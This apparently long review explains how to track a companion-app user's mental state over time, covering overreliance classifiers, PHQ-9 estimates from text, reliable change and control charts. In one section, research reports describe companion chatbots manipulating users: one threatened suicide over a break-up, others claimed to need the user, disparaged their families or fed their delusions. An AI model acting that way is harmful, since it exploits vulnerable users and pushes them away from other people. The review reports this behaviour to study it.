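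That estimate may be too low, because half the negatives in the test were deliberately difficult examples that showed some other overreliance behaviour. If all the false positives came from these, precision in ordinary conversation would be about 56%. Either way, a single flagged message is weak evidence about Dana.

### EmoClassifiers

The EmoClassifiers, which Phang and colleagues built to study ChatGPT, label whole conversations instead of individual messages. They consist of 25 prompts, each of which has a language model check for one kind of emotional cue. Five broad classifiers first check the conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If one gives a positive result, related narrower classifiers check for specific cues. Twelve cover the user's messages (e.g. seeking support), six cover the assistant's (e.g. using a pet name) and two cover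 a message together with its reply.

A narrower classifier runs only if at least one related broad classifier returns yes. Otherwise, its result is recorded as no. This saves a lot of computation because most ChatGPT conversations have little emotional content. But if the first stage wrongly returns no, the system misses every cue in that conversation.

Phang and colleagues scored each user by the share of their conversations in which a classifier detected a given cue. Among the heavy voice users they followed, most triggered a typical classifier rarely or never, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. People who said they considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have higher scores, which is some evidence that the labels capture something real. But the researchers checked each classifier against only a small set of examples, and they present the results as descriptive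 statistics. A monitor that used these scores to judge Dana individually would rely on the classifiers more heavily than the study did.

The standard rule for combining messages counts a whole conversation as positive if any one message is positive, which can create a false trend over time. Phang and colleagues warn that this rule favours false positives in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another, it would flag about 10% of harmless conversations with 10 messages and 63% of those with 100. Dana's conversations grow longer every month, so her share of "emotional" conversations would rise even if the content of her messages stayed the same.

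### What the companion writes

The companion's replies show what a user is exposed to, which can include pressure that the user has not noticed or would not report. They don't show how the user is doing. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with a companion, most of whom also shared excerpts from their chats.

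Some companions claimed to need the user. When one participant complained that he was tired of studying, his companion said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He then began asking about its worries. Other companions made it hard to leave. One threatened suicide when a participant tried to break up with it. Another participant decided to quit the app Kindroid but went back because the animated characters seemed alive.

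Companions also criticized the people in users' lives, sometimes gently. One suggested that a participant's parents might not understand what a concert meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if nobody else understood. Another acted so jealous of a participant's boyfriend that the participant started calling him her "boy best friend" in their chats. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from online communities and among people who had posted about their relationships, so these cases show that such replies occur, but not how common they are.

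A single reply can also show signs of both encouraging and discouraging human contact. One companion told a participant that it would be good for her to go out and talk to people, and added that until then she would always have it. Separate classifiers for the two behaviors could both reasonably flag that message.

Follow-up questions are even harder to interpret. Chen and Hiniker describe companions that ended every turn with a question, and count this as coaxing. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, see follow-up questions as useful friction that can keep a chatbot from going along with a distressed user. They sorted chatbot replies into seven categories and found that GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer such questions over four weekly conversations. Both views are plausible, and which one applies depends largely on when the question is asked. A question may help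 Dana think after she describes a bad day, but can keep her awake if she has already said good night. A label for replies that discourage leaving should therefore apply only after the user has tried to leave.

Automatic labeling can badly undercount some kinds of replies. The model that Chu and colleagues used to label replies found only about a third of those that pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere. An app that challenged Dana every few days could therefore look as if it never did.

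Companion-side signals also change whenever the company updates its model. If Dana's companion becomes clingier in the same week as everyone else's, the update is the likely cause. The clinginess may still be bad for her, but it is not evidence that she has changed.

### How very long conversations develop

Most of these studies cover short histories. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses some of the longest available, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The logs came from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. For the 11 users with dated messages, the logs spanned between 346 and 1,006 days. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the user had invented faster-than-light travel. A language model labelled every message using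 28 codes, some for the user and some for the chatbot.

When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after messages without it. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or ascribed grand significance to the user's ideas. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. These are correlations, so romantic talk may prolong a conversation, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to turn to it.

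Session length alone is also a poor guide. Of the 14 users in the logs with more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their history. One had a conversation of 5,067 messages near the start. A relationship can also continue across many separate conversations, and one user kept pasting the same message into new chats to restore the chatbot's personality. If a monitor checked only for lengthening conversations, a person could appear to improve after an early peak while getting worse. Total messages per day across all conversations would be a safer measure.

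Everyone in the sample reported harm, so the study has no comparison group, and some of the same patterns may be common among people who are not harmed. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe these cases and cannot be used to distinguish delusional conversations from others. The model's labels were also noisy. In a random sample of messages, a majority of human raters disagreed with 30 of the model's 49 flags.

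### Why roleplay misleads classifiers

Many people write stories with their companions, and these stories can put every warning sign into both the user's and the companion's messages. If Dana is writing a vampire romance with the app, she may type, "I have nobody else in the world, and I will die if he leaves." A classifier that reads only this line and a few around it may not be able to tell that a character is speaking.

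Researchers usually deal with this by discarding transcripts. Nguyen and colleagues selected their 41 transcripts by hand. Chu and colleagues drew on the same pool of donations and excluded roleplay and very short conversations, which reduced 553 transcripts to 145. No company could sort millions of conversations by hand, and even careful sorting misses some fiction. For example, one of the 12 transcripts in which Nguyen and colleagues found harm centres on a fictional break-up.

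Discarding all roleplay would also miss some of the people it is most important to find, because the fiction can be part of how the problem develops. Moore and colleagues describe a user who was writing a screenplay with a chatbot, became attached to one of the characters, and developed romantic feelings for the chatbot after it produced love letters.

Labeling roleplay is better than deleting it. A monitor can track messages in the user's own voice separately from messages in a story, and investigate large changes in the balance between them. The labels will contain errors. Moore and colleagues went through many rounds of revision to separate roleplay from sincere statements and still did not fully succeed. Usage signals avoid this problem, because someone who stays up writing until 4 a.m. loses sleep whether the messages are fiction or sincere.

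### Turning labels into a weekly rate

To follow Dana over time, a monitor has to turn thousands of message labels into one number per week. Suppose a detector flags messages in which she depends on the app for comfort. For each week, the analyst excludes roleplay and calculates the share of her remaining messages that the detector flagged.

| Week | Messages written | In roleplay | Counted | Flagged | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
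|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | 220 | 20 | 200 | 16 | 8% | 4% |
| Early February | 25 | 0 | 25 | 4 | 16% | 15% |
| Mid-March | 340 | 40 | 300 | 33 | 11% | 8% |
| Mid-May | 600 | 100 | 500 | 85 | 17% | 16% |

The number of flagged messages rises from 16 in January to 85 in May, but much of that increase comes from Dana writing more. The observed rate, which adjusts for this, roughly doubles from 8% to 17%.

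The last column corrects for the detector's errors. Suppose a hand-checked sample of messages shows that the detector catches 80% of real cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of other messages (its false-positive rate). The corrected rate is the observed rate minus the false-positive rate, divided by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. For May, that is (17 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 16%. In January, more than half of the flags were probably false, so the corrected rate has quadrupled while the observed rate only doubled. Detector errors tend to make real changes look smaller, especially when the behaviour is rare. The correction gives a better weekly total, but it can't identify which flags were wrong.

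In early February Dana was visiting her parents and barely used the app. Four of her 25 messages that week were flagged. That rate is almost as high as in May, but its ordinary 95% interval is much wider, at about 6% to 35% compared with about 14% to 21% for May. Both intervals should be wider still, because messages from the same conversation resemble each other. The analyst should keep the number of messages next to each rate, so that a method such as a control chart can give quiet weeks less weight. A week with no messages has no rate, and recording it as zero would falsely suggest an improvement.

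Some signals should be measured both per week and per hour of conversation. Dana's mentions of friends fell from nine a week in January to two in June, while her time on the app roughly tripled. Her hourly rate fell from about 3 to 0.2, but it would have dropped by two-thirds even if she had kept mentioning friends nine times a week, because she was talking for longer. A fall in the weekly count is stronger evidence of isolation, since longer sessions can't produce it.

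Each behaviour should have its own time series. Nguyen and colleagues advise against a single overreliance score, because dependence, deference and exclusivity are different things. A combined score could also hide a rise in exclusivity, which is rare, behind ordinary variation in how much someone shares about their life.

Finally, the analyst has to use the same detector for the whole period. If the company switches the detector to a more sensitive language model in April, every user's rate will jump that week. The analyst can avoid this by running the new detector over the old messages too, if the company has kept them.

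## Estimating symptoms from text and measuring change between sessions

A weekly rate of flagged messages measures how often Dana behaves in a certain way, but not how depressed she is. One way to estimate that is to train a language model to predict her PHQ-9 score from her conversations. Dana would not have to answer any questions, and the app would have a new estimate whenever she used it.

### How the Ash model estimates a PHQ-9 score

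The first large test of this approach on chatbot conversations comes from Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,953 people who filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation and then exchanged at least ten messages with Ash in their first week.

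A language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, and its final layer normally turns that list into a probability for each possible next word. The researchers took an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, and replaced this final layer with one that outputs a single number, the estimated PHQ-9 score. They then trained the model on the first-week conversations of 3,111 users to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and each user's real score. They used another 420 users to choose between versions of the model and kept the last 422 for the final test.

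Only 3.2% of these users scored in the lowest band, from 0 to 4, so the model had few examples of how people who are well write. To find more, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate scores for users who had not completed the questionnaire, and kept the 521 it placed below 10. An early version of their own model then scored another 1,892 users across the whole range, and an improved version scored them again. These pseudo-labels, which are estimates used in place of real scores during training, brought the training set to 5,524 users, but they can also pass on the mistakes of the model that made them.

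The final system averages the predictions of two models trained with pseudo-labels. Its estimates for the test users were off by 3.98 points on average (mean absolute error), compared with 4.07 for a model trained on real scores alone. The gain was larger when every severity band counted equally, with the error falling from 4.67 to 4.22. Guessing the average score for everyone would give an error of about 5, judging from the spread of scores in the sample.

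The correlation between estimated and real scores was 0.67. The AUC at the cutoff of 10 was 0.88, which means that a randomly chosen user at or above the cutoff would get a higher estimate than a randomly chosen user below it 88% of the time. That is a good result for ranking people by severity. Tieleman and colleagues cite earlier studies of Facebook posts and text messages that found correlations of only 0.29 to 0.39.

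All seven researchers work for Slingshot AI and hold equity in it. Neither the conversations nor the training code is public, so outside groups will have to repeat the work on other data to check it.

### Pull toward the average and other limits

The model overestimates low scores and underestimates high ones. It placed one of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms in the right band, and 51 of the 127 with severe symptoms. Training it to minimise squared error encourages this, because the best guess for an ambiguous conversation lies between the possible scores, usually nearer to the training group's average of about 16.

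This pull toward the average matters even more for measuring change. If a model's estimates are right on average and correlate 0.67 with real scores, a real 10-point difference between two people will appear as about 4.5 points (10 × 0.67²). If the same shrinkage applied to one person over time, a 6-point worsening in Dana would appear as less than 3 points.

Dana also differs from the people in the sample. They had sought help from a mental health app, and 81.8% of them scored 10 or more. At that cutoff, the model had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 64%, and 91% of the users it flagged were true cases. But flagging everyone would have been right 80% of the time. If only one in five users of a companion app scored 10 or more, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 39% of flagged users would be true cases.

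Ash users often describe their mood and sleep, whereas Dana writes that she is tired and that work was fine. Her messages may be more like the ordinary texts and posts that earlier models used to predict depression, with poor results. Accuracy may also vary between groups of users. In one of the Facebook studies that Tieleman and colleagues cite, a model trained on White participants had a correlation of 0.39 for White participants but 0.13 for Black participants.

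Some of the four-point error comes from the questionnaire answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare 750 transcripts with the users' answers, and it found that 10.1% of the transcripts contradicted the score, including a third of those in the lowest band. Some users had given the same answer to all nine questions, perhaps to get through them quickly. Users also answered the PHQ-9, which covers the previous two weeks, before the week of conversations, so any real change in between counted as error.

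The model's input also includes Ash's replies. Tieleman and colleagues mention earlier research showing that many models trained on clinical interviews got their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted questions instead of the participant's words. If the Ash model relies partly on these replies, chatbot updates could distort its estimates, just as they distort other companion-side signals.

The study's main limitation for monitoring is that each user had only one questionnaire score and one estimate, so the results can't show whether the estimate rises when a person gets worse. Tieleman and colleagues say the model needs to be validated against changes in individual users over time before anyone uses it for alerts. They also point out that its average error is close to 5 points, the change on the PHQ-9 that clinicians generally consider meaningful.

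### The error of a difference

A change score combines the errors of two estimates. Suppose the model's January estimate is Dana's true score plus an error e₁, and its June estimate is her true score plus an error e₂. Subtracting the first from the second gives her true change plus e₂ − e₁. If both errors have the same standard deviation, SD, and their correlation is ρ, the variance of e₂ − e₁ is SD² + SD² − 2ρSD². Taking the square root gives the typical error in the estimated change:

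SD of the difference = SD × √(2(1 − ρ))

When ρ is close to 1, the model makes nearly the same mistake both times, and the mistakes cancel. For instance, if Dana always plays down her feelings and the model always scores her three points too low, its estimate of her change will still be right. When ρ is 0, the mistakes don't cancel, and the estimated change is about 1.4 times as uncertain as either score.

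If errors follow a bell curve, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard deviation (SD), so a mean absolute error of 4 points implies an SD of about 5. The table shows the results for different values of ρ.

| Correlation between the errors (ρ) | SD of the difference | Change needed to rule out chance at the 95% level | Unchanged users who would appear at least 5 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
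| 0 | 7.1 | 13.9 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 5.9 | 11.6 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1% |

With independent errors, an alert set at a 5-point rise would flag about a quarter of the people who had not changed. Even with errors correlated at ρ = 0.7, it would flag one in ten of them at every comparison.

ρ is unknown for the Ash model, because measuring it would require at least two questionnaires and two estimates per person. Even a high ρ would not show that the model measures worsening accurately. The pull toward the average produces the same error twice in someone whose true score stays the same, which raises ρ in a mostly stable group. But when someone gets worse, the pull changes with their true score and hides part of the worsening.

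### The Reliable Change Index

Psychotherapy researchers have the same problem when they want to know whether a particular client has improved. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, set out what is now the standard test, the Reliable Change Index. It divides the change in a person's score by the typical error of a difference:

Index = (second score − first score) / S_diff

S_diff is √2 times the standard error of measurement, which is s × √(1 − r). Here s is the standard deviation of scores in a comparable group, and r is the questionnaire's test-retest reliability, the correlation between scores when people answer it twice within a short time. This is the earlier formula for the error of a difference with ρ set to 0. Measurement error alone would produce an index above 1.96 or below −1.96 in only 5% of people who had not changed, so it is an unlikely explanation for a change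 that large. In Jacobson and Truax's example, a client's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 and S_diff is 4.74, so the index is 15 / 4.74, or 3.16.

For the PHQ-9, *Web-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Depression in People With Diabetes Mellitus* uses a test-retest reliability of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 5.34. These give a standard error of measurement of 2.1 and an S_diff of 3.0, so a change has to exceed 5.9 points to count as reliable. England's public talking-therapy programme counts a rise of 6 points or more as reliable deterioration, according to *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services*.

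Suppose Dana's PHQ-9 score was 6 in January and 12 in June. If she filled in the questionnaire both times, her index is 6 / 3.0, or about 2.0, just above the 1.96 threshold. If the scores were text estimates with an SD of 5 and independent errors, it would be 6 / 7.1, or 0.85. If those errors were correlated at ρ = 0.7, it would be 1.55, still below the threshold. Both text-based figures assume that the model captured all six points of her change.

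The threshold depends on which figures go into the formula. Many researchers replace test-retest reliability with internal consistency, which measures how closely the answers to different questions agree on a single occasion. *Psychosocial hazards, posttraumatic stress disorder, complex posttraumatic stress disorder, depression, and anxiety* reports an internal consistency of 0.89 for the PHQ-9, which would lower the threshold to about 5 points. With the wider spread of scores among Ash users and a reliability of 0.84, the threshold would be about 7. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, calls the choice of reliability figure an unresolved dispute. Test-retest reliability suits a monitor better because a monitor compares scores over time, and ideally it would be measured in companion users.

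A change below the threshold may still be real. In *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, McAleavey criticises the index as insufficient or invalid for several common uses. A calculation in the paper's supplement (2023) shows that the index detects a true change as large as S_diff only 17% of the time, and that the measured change in those cases is on average about 2.5 times too large. For the PHQ-9, that would mean missing about five in six people who worsened by 3 points and greatly overstating the change in the rest.

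A person may notice a change of three points on the PHQ-9. In *How much change is enough?*, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) followed 400 British primary care patients, who filled in the questionnaire four times, two weeks apart, and said each time whether they felt better, the same or worse. A fall of about 2 points best separated those who felt better from those who felt the same. Scores rose less in people who felt worse than they fell in people who felt better, so Dana might well notice a decline long before her score passed the 6-point threshold.

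The index is therefore better for confirming a large change than for catching a slow one early. Comparing only January with June also ignores the four months in between. *The Duration-Adjusted Reliable Change Index* adapts the method to symptom changes of different durations, which makes it better suited to monitoring.

### LongCounsel-8

To test whether a method can track change, researchers need several conversations with the same person and a depression score for each conversation. Real data of this kind are rarely public. *LONGCOUNSEL-8* (Li, He and Wu, September 2026) provides a synthetic substitute, with five counselling sessions for each of 7,749 simulated clients.

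Each simulated client has a background adapted from a published counselling case and five PHQ-8 depression scores from a real person followed for a year in another study. For every score, the researchers found a real survey response with the same total and used it to set the severity of each symptom. One language model played the client and another the counsellor for 20 exchanges. The client model received descriptions of everyday behaviour that reflected its symptoms, and it revealed those symptoms in conversation without giving numbers. Because the researchers set the score before each session, they knew the true size of every change.

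The study tested five existing methods in nine configurations. Some had a language model rate symptoms or fill in questionnaires from the transcript, while others learned directly from the text. In the main dataset, the best configuration's estimates of a single session's score were off by 2.59 points on average, compared with 3.90 for always guessing the typical score.

None of the methods estimated change between neighbouring sessions as accurately as assuming that nobody changed. The best method had an average error of 2.71 points, compared with 2.48 for the no-change assumption. The method with the best single-session scores had an average error of 3.06.

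A method can estimate session scores accurately just by distinguishing clients who are generally more depressed from those who are less so. In these data, 77% of the variation in scores was between clients, and a client's score changed by only 2.48 points on average from one session to the next. Li and colleagues calculated that predicting each client's own average score at every session would give an error of 1.70 points, lower than any of the methods achieved, without detecting any change.

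For the configurations that used only the current session, the ratio of change error to session error implies that ρ, the correlation between the errors of neighbouring sessions, is roughly 0.3 to 0.5. If the Ash model's errors were similarly correlated, its estimates of change would typically be off by 5 to 6 points, about as much as the change a clinician would want to detect.

The methods can still be useful even though they did worse than assuming no change. Half the clients in the main dataset were stable, so that assumption was often nearly right, but a monitor that relied on it would never raise an alert. When a client's score moved by at least 5 points, the methods that used only the current session got the direction right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 56% for the best baseline that ignored the conversations. The text therefore contains information about large changes, though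 the methods estimate their size poorly.

The methods were much worse at detecting when a client crossed the screening cutoff of 10. None detected more than a third of crossings in the main dataset, or more than 40% in a second large one. To detect a crossing, a method has to place both sessions on the correct side of the cutoff, and about two-thirds of those sessions had scores within 3 points of it. An alert that depended on Dana's estimated score passing 10 would probably miss when her actual score did.

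Adding the earlier sessions to a method's input reduced the average error in the estimated changes, but mainly by making all of them smaller. One method estimated real improvements of about 7 points as 2.3 points on average without the earlier sessions, and as 0.4 with them. Its estimates of large worsenings shrank less, from 2.0 points to 1.5. Li and colleagues suggest that symptoms described in earlier sessions keep the estimate high after the client has recovered. In a monitor, this could keep an alert about Dana active for weeks after she felt better.

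*EmoTrack* (Wu, Li and He, 2026), a newer method from the same group, is designed to control this effect. It uses a memory of the previous session and learns how much that memory should influence each symptom's score. EmoTrack had lower overall error than its competitors across five datasets, but that comparison measured only the accuracy of current scores. Li and colleagues did not include it among the five methods they tested on change.

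### Limits of synthetic clients

LongCounsel-8 shows that accurate scores for each session do not guarantee accurate estimates of the change between sessions. This follows from the arithmetic, so it holds for real clients as well as simulated ones. The exact figures are less likely to carry over to companion users. The researchers put clues to the client's symptoms in every simulated session, while a real user may talk about a television series for a week and never mention how she slept. But a companion app may have hundreds of messages a week from Dana, far more than the 20 client messages in each simulated session.

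Also, each simulated client's background, depression scores and symptom pattern come from different real people, and nothing ensures that they fit together. The scores come from measurements three months apart, but the models' instructions gave only the order of the sessions, so the data contain no gradual week-by-week decline like Dana's.

Li and colleagues checked realism by having a language model distinguish excerpts of their simulated dialogues from transcripts of counselling videos. It was right 69% to 74% of the time, and chance would be 50%, so the simulations were still noticeably different. Li and colleagues say that no one should use a method to monitor real people based on this benchmark alone. The test also did not include the Ash model, and a large model fine-tuned on thousands of real conversations might track change better.

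### Asking the user instead

The simplest alternative is for the app to give Dana the PHQ-8 every few weeks. Using the figures above, the typical error in measured change is about 3 points for the PHQ-8, compared with 5 to 7 for text estimates. The PHQ-8 also covers appetite and concentration, which she might never bring up.

The drawback is dropout, as in the companion studies. Kounali and colleagues interviewed patients at home or at their doctor's surgery, and still reached only 77% of them at the fourth round, six weeks in. Dropout is much worse in app-based studies. Tieleman and colleagues cite an analysis of eight remote health studies with more than 100,000 participants, in which median retention was 5.5 days. They also cite a study in which people whose depression did not improve stopped completing the PHQ-9 sooner than those who got better.

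An even shorter question might help. Dana could pick a few words each week to describe how she has been, which would take seconds. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) compared ways of scoring depression, anxiety and worry from people's own words. Scores were markedly less reliable when people wrote free text than when they chose words from a list or wrote single words or short phrases.

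Averaging several text estimates would also reduce their error. If ρ is 0.3 and the rest of the error is independent from week to week, comparing the average of four weekly estimates with the average of four later ones cuts the typical error from 5.9 points to about 3, which matches the error from comparing two questionnaires. A running average such as EWMA has a similar effect and updates with each new estimate. But averaging reduces only random error, so if the model's estimates show half of Dana's real change, their average will too.

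The two methods work better together. When Dana's averaged text estimates rise, the app can give her the PHQ-8 that week and use her answers to judge how much she has changed. It should also give the questionnaire at fixed intervals, even when the estimates haven't risen. Otherwise it would miss people who got worse while their estimates stayed flat, and its developers couldn't learn how often that happens.

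## Detecting a shift from a user's own baseline

An app that gives Dana a questionnaire when her estimates rise needs a rule for telling a real rise from her ordinary ups and downs. The same rule can work on any series of numbers about one person, such as text estimates, minutes per night or weekly rates of flagged messages. Manufacturers have used such rules for decades to detect problems such as a machine starting to underfill bottles. Psychologists now apply them to mood ratings and GPS data from phones.

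The standard tool is a control chart, which raises an alarm when a running statistic leaves the range expected from the baseline period. Psychologists have most often studied the version that uses an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), a running mean that gives recent observations more weight.

### Building the chart

Smit, Schat and Ceulemans (2022), in *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes*, explain how to build an EWMA chart for a single person. For Dana's minutes per night, the steps are:

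1. Collect a baseline. In January and February her sessions average 27 minutes, with a standard deviation (SD) of 12.
2. Standardise each new night by subtracting the baseline average and dividing by the baseline SD: z_t = (minutes − 27) / 12. A 51-minute night has a z of 2. For a measure such as mood, where a fall is the bad direction, reverse the sign.
3. Smooth the scores. Starting from E_0 = 0, calculate E_t = λz_t + (1 − λ)E_(t−1) each night. With λ = 0.1, tonight counts for 10% of the average, last night for 9%, the night before for 8.1%, and so on.
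4. Set a limit of L√(λ/(2 − λ)). With λ = 0.1 and L = 2.4, the limit is 0.55.
5. Monitor. From 1 March, update E every night and raise an alarm when it exceeds the limit.

The square root in step 4 is the SD of E when nothing has changed and the nights are independent. Each update multiplies the old variance of E by (1 − λ)² and adds λ², so the variance settles at λ/(2 − λ). For λ = 0.1, the SD is 0.23, compared with 1 for a single night, which makes small, lasting changes much easier to see in E than in single nights.

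Suppose Dana's sessions lengthen steadily over March, from 27 minutes to 47. If we ignore night-to-night variation, E passes 0.55 on 18 March. Her session that night lasts about 39 minutes, which is only one SD above her normal level and would not indicate a shift on its own.

L determines how often the chart raises a false alarm. Statisticians measure this by the average run length, the average number of observations before the first alarm. *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* (Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans, 2026) gives an average run length of about 370 observations for a chart with L = 2.4 and λ = 0.1 that looks only for rises, when nothing has changed. With daily data, that is about one false alarm per user per year, so an app with many users would produce many false alarms.

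A higher L makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes. Smit and colleagues recommend choosing the run length based on the consequences of an alarm. More false alarms are acceptable if the app only asks Dana a few extra questions than if a clinician phones her. The choice of λ matters less. Lower values suit smaller changes, but in one patient's activity data, halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 moved the first alarm by only five days.

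### CUSUM, jumps and slow drifts

The main alternative to EWMA is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It adds up how far each score exceeds a small allowance, k:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The sum starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when it passes a threshold, h. On ordinary nights, z is below k at least about half the time, so subtracting the allowance tends to bring the sum back towards zero. Taking the maximum with zero stops a run of short sessions from building up a negative sum that would delay a later alarm. The last night on which S was zero gives a rough estimate of when the change began.

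Two hypothetical cases show how these charts respond to different kinds of change in a user whose scores have no random variation. In the first, the user's level jumps by 1 SD and stays there. In the second, it drifts upwards by 0.01 SD a day, which for Dana would be about seven extra seconds a night. The CUSUM thresholds in the table (about 4.1 for k = 0.5 and 6.7 for k = 0.25) come from a standard approximation and give about the same false alarm rate as the EWMA chart.

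| Chart | Alarm after a sudden 1 SD rise | Alarm after a drift of 0.01 SD a day |
|---|---|---|
| EWMA, fixed baseline | Day 8 | Day 65 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 | Day 9 | Day 79 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25 | Day 9 | Day 62 |
| EWMA, baseline from the previous 28 days | Never | Never |

After the sudden rise, E equals 1 − 0.9^t, which is 0.52 on day 7 and 0.57 on day 8. During the drift, E settles about nine days behind the true level, so it doesn't pass 0.55 until day 65, when the user is 0.65 SD above normal. Random variation would make these alarms earlier for some users and later for others.

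In the last row, the developer keeps re-estimating the baseline from recent data, since people's habits change and a two-month-old baseline can look out of date. The average of the previous 28 days reflects the user's level about 14.5 days ago. However long the drift lasts, each new day is only 0.145 SD above that average, and E levels off far below the limit. After a year, the user would be 3.65 SD above the original level without an alarm. This chart even narrowly misses the sudden rise, as E peaks at 0.548 on day 13 and then falls as the new level enters the baseline.

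A monitor for slow change needs a fixed baseline, which the developer replaces only for a documented reason. With that baseline, the choice between EWMA and CUSUM is mostly a matter of convenience. Smit and colleagues report that CUSUM was not consistently worse than EWMA in simulations, but it has no simple formula for its control limits.

### Bayesian online change-point detection

EWMA and CUSUM give a yes-or-no alarm. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that instead gives probabilities for whether and when a change occurred. A change point is the time at which the process that generates a series of measurements changes, and the run length, r, is the number of observations since the last change point. (This differs from the average run length of a control chart.) The method keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates all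 of them with each new observation.

For each run length, it calculates how probable tonight's session would be given only the sessions since that run began. Call this π_r. It also needs H, the chance of a change on any given night, which is 1/250 if the developer expects a change about every 250 nights. The update is then:

- the run continues, and its length goes from r to r + 1: P(r) × π_r × (1 − H)
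- a new run starts, with length 0: the sum of P(r) × π_r × H over all r

Dividing every result by their total turns them back into probabilities.

For example, suppose there is a 90% probability that Dana's sessions haven't changed since January and a 10% probability that they changed five nights ago. We would expect a session of about 27 minutes (SD 12) if they haven't changed and about 45 minutes (SD 13) if they have. A 50-minute session is 5.4 times as probable if they have changed, so observing one raises the probability of a recent change from 10% to 37%. A second 50-minute session raises it to 76%, and a third to about 94%.

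The alarm should use the total probability that the current run began recently, for instance within the past two weeks. With a constant H, the probability that a new run started tonight equals H whatever the data, because one observation can't yet show whether a new level has begun, so an alarm based on that probability would never go off.

This method suits sudden changes better than slow ones, because Adams and MacKay assume that the level stays constant between change points. If Dana's sessions drift upwards, the algorithm may split the drift into several small steps and treat each as a new level. It would then report no recent change, even though her sessions are far above her original baseline. A developer can fix this by also comparing the average since the last change point with that baseline.

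### Finding change points in a finished record

All these methods work live, using only the data collected so far. Retrospective segmentation instead divides a complete record into phases and can use later data to decide where each phase began.

*Explainable Detection of Depression Status Shifts from User Digital Traces* (Belcastro, Gervino and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds change points in Reddit and Twitter posts. A language classifier rates each post for signs of depression (none, moderate or severe), and the program averages the ratings by day and smooths them. It then draws a straight line from the first day to the last, finds the day farthest from the line, and splits the record there. It keeps splitting the worst-fitting piece until there are ten, and the boundaries between them are the change points. A language model then summarizes each piece.

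This procedure would not work as an alarm for Dana. The smoothing for each day uses the days after it, and each new post can shift the splits by moving the end of the last line. The procedure also doesn't control false alarms, because it will usually find ten phases even in the record of someone whose mood only fluctuates. *Testing for the Presence of Correlation Changes in a Multivariate Time Series* describes a more cautious retrospective method that first tests whether the record contains any change.

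The evaluation also doesn't establish whether the change points are real. Belcastro and colleagues had four language models compare their segmented summaries with ones written directly from the posts. The models preferred the segmented summaries, and GPT 5.2 rated their sensitivity to change points at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for the direct ones. These results show that the segmented summaries describe phases more clearly, but nobody checked the dates of the change points against clinical records.

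Segmentation is still useful after an alarm. If Dana's chart crosses its limit on 18 March, a program can segment her record to estimate when the change started. A start date that coincides with a new job or a new version of the app would suggest where to look for a cause.

### Choosing the baseline period

A short baseline gives poor estimates of what is normal. With 28 independent nights, the average has a typical error of 1/√28, or 0.19 SD. If Dana's baseline average were that much too low, E would hover around 0.19 even if her habits stayed the same. A further rise of only 0.36 would then cause a false alarm. A baseline average that was too high would hide real changes.

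One test of personal limits suggests that this is a serious problem. In *Control charts for monitoring mood stability as a predictor of severe episodes*, Vazquez-Montes, Stevens and colleagues (2018) analysed weekly questionnaires from 146 people with bipolar disorder. They used simpler control rules, which look for single high scores or short runs of them. With limits based on the average of all participants, an alarm came in the four weeks before 33% of depressive episodes, compared with 18% when limits were based on each person's own eight-week baseline. For manic episodes, the figures were 30% with group limits and 28% with personal limits. These differences may be due to chance, but personal limits showed no advantage.

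Eight weekly scores are very few for estimating anyone's normal level and variation, so this doesn't refute the case for comparing Dana with herself. It does suggest a compromise for new users, in which the app starts with limits typical of similar users and shifts towards personal ones as data accumulate.

Most of the alarms were also false. Only 9% of those for depression and 7% of those for mania were followed by an episode within four weeks. These figures count every alarm separately, so one person with a long run of high scores could produce many false alarms.

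A longer baseline risks including a change. Smit and colleagues illustrate this with a patient whose grandmother died on day 45 of a study. With a 44-day baseline, the chart showed that the patient's sadness rose soon after the death and stayed high. A 74-day baseline included the first weeks of grief, which made the limits higher and wider, so sadness seemed to return to normal for a while although it had not. A clinician relying on the second chart might have stopped helping too early. Before fixing a baseline, an analyst should check it for trends and known events.

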